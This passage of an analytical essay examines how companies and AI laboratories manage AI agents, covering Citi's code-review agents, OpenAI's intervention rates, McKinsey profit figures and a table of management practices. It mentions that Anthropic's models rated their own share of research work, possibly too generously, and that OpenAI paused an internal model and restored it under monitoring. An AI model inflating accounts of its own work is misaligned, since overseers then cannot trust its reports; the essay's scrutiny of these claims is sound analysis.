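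The nearest equivalent in accounting would be moving ten years of records to new software. An agent could do that quickly, and a program could check that every balance matches the one in the old system. A new dispute with a supplier has no earlier answer to check against, so the Bun example does not suggest that one person could supervise fifty agents settling disputes.

Citi, the American bank, has given agents to its 40,000 developers for tasks such as reviewing code and upgrading the software that connects its systems, according to American Banker's *How Citi, Citizens, TD deploy AI agents without upsetting humans*. It chose these tasks because they are deterministic and easy to test. A person oversees the agents, which have done more than a million code reviews. Upgrades fit that description well, because the connected systems either work afterwards or do not, but reviews fit it less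 well, because nothing fails when a reviewer overlooks a fault.

### The laboratories' use of their own agents

The companies that build the models have delegated more of their own work to agents than most of their customers have. They report on this themselves, and they have commercial reasons to make their models and their rate of progress look impressive.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. People still directed the work. The figure is also a poor measure of how much of the engineering Claude did, since deciding what to build and working out why it fails can take longer than writing the code.

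In September Anthropic tried to measure the work more directly, and reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. The models may have applied too loose a definition of leading, and the share would also change if staff asked Claude to do different kinds of work. It would be much more convincing to have outside researchers rate a sample of the work without knowing who did it.

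OpenAI has published a less flattering figure: a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. If the agents succeeded at 40% of such tasks, for instance, they completed fewer than 20% without help. An accounts department should likewise count both the invoices its agent settles and those it settles without help, because an invoice that a clerk has to correct twice may take as much of the clerk's time as one the clerk handles from the start. OpenAI's figure is more believable than most because the company had little to gain from publishing it.

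In July 2026 OpenAI paused an internal model that worked on long tasks, then restored it with monitoring. A manager might suspend an employee and bring them back under supervision, and an IT department does the same with faulty software. Pausing a model stops more work than suspending one employee, because every copy of the model stops at once.

Monitoring matters more for long tasks because the result arrives late. If an agent works for two days and a reviewer sees only the finished product, a bad decision in the first hour has affected everything since. Monitoring can catch that decision before the work is finished, if the monitor can recognise it as bad.

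These companies' experience is a poor guide to what an ordinary firm can expect, because their staff know the models better than other users do, much of their work comes with automated tests, and they can run an agent many times and keep the best result. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after that pause because of problems with its scope, which would also matter in any accounts department.

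### The missing effect on profits

In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, the share of large organisations scaling agents had risen from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of all respondents reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

These two numbers give some reason to doubt the value of agents, but less than they appear to. The 40% covers only large organisations. If those made up a third of the sample, which is an assumption, a rise of 13 points among them would be a rise of about 4 points across all respondents. Even if every firm that had newly scaled agents had also begun to report an effect on profit, the share reporting one would have risen only from 37% to 41%.

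Many of those firms had probably reported an effect already, since firms that scale agents tend to have used other AI for years. The question measures how many firms notice an effect, not how large it is, so a firm that answered "yes" in 2025 can only answer "yes" again in 2026, however much its profits have grown.

The savings in the published cases are also small relative to the revenue of the firms that report them. Salesforce's $100 million is about 0.26% of its revenue of $37.9 billion in the year to January 2025. Klarna's $60 million, if saved in a single year, would be about 1.7% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Savings of that size are worth having, but a rise in wages or a bad month of sales could easily hide them.

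Another possible explanation is that many firms are scaling agents that do not earn back what they cost. Demirer and colleagues found that large gains in writing code shrank before they reached customers, and something similar could happen in other departments. McKinsey's figures are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the others, and neither are the cases above, nearly all of which omit error rates and review costs.

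### Software, staff or neither

The names firms give their agents are a poor indication of how they manage them. Tracing where each management practice comes from is more useful.

| Practice | Firm | Closest to managing |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager, email address and performance review | BNY | Staff |
| Corrective action plan, promotion and retirement | Truist (planned) | Staff in name, mostly software in substance |
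| People for difficult or valued customers | Klarna | Staff, as in any call centre with senior advisers |
| Log of every action | BNY | Software |
| Fixed rules for critical actions | Salesforce | Software |
| Existing tests that decide whether work is acceptable | Bun, Citi | Software |
| Pausing a model and restoring it with monitoring | OpenAI | Either |
| Several copies of one worker, each with separate access | BNY | Neither |
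| Counting how often a person rescued a successful task | OpenAI | Neither |

The practices that can stop a wrong action mostly come from software. BNY's access limits, Salesforce's rules and Bun's tests work the same way whether or not anyone calls an agent an employee. The practices that come from managing staff mostly establish who is responsible and whom to ask, which a software register can also do.

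The two practices that fit neither employees nor ordinary programs are fairly modest. The first is running the same agent in several places with different access permissions in each. A firm can't do this with a clerk, and few would bother with an ordinary program, which can't decide to look somewhere unexpected. The second is counting how often people have to rescue the agent. A manager who helps a clerk hopes the clerk will need less help next time, and a programmer who repairs a program expects the repair to last. An agent's need for help may stay the same until the model changes, so the firm has to measure it as a continuing demand on staff time.

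In their August article, Ferrazzi and Smith found that people treat an agent as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert, and they argue that the same agent may need different treatment in different tasks. Of these, service provider best describes the invoice agent. The firm defines the result it wants, the limits and the cases that must come back to a person, and leaves the method to the agent, as firms already do with a payroll bureau or a cleaning contractor.

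They also want firms to keep calling agents teammates, as long as the firms set clear standards and ownership. Vibhor Rastogi of Citi Ventures, Citi's investment arm, similarly told Ransbotham and colleagues that firms should treat agents like coworkers who need training and coaching. Yet Citi's developers get reliable work from agents by giving them tasks that are easy to test, which is a sound way to use any machine whose output varies.
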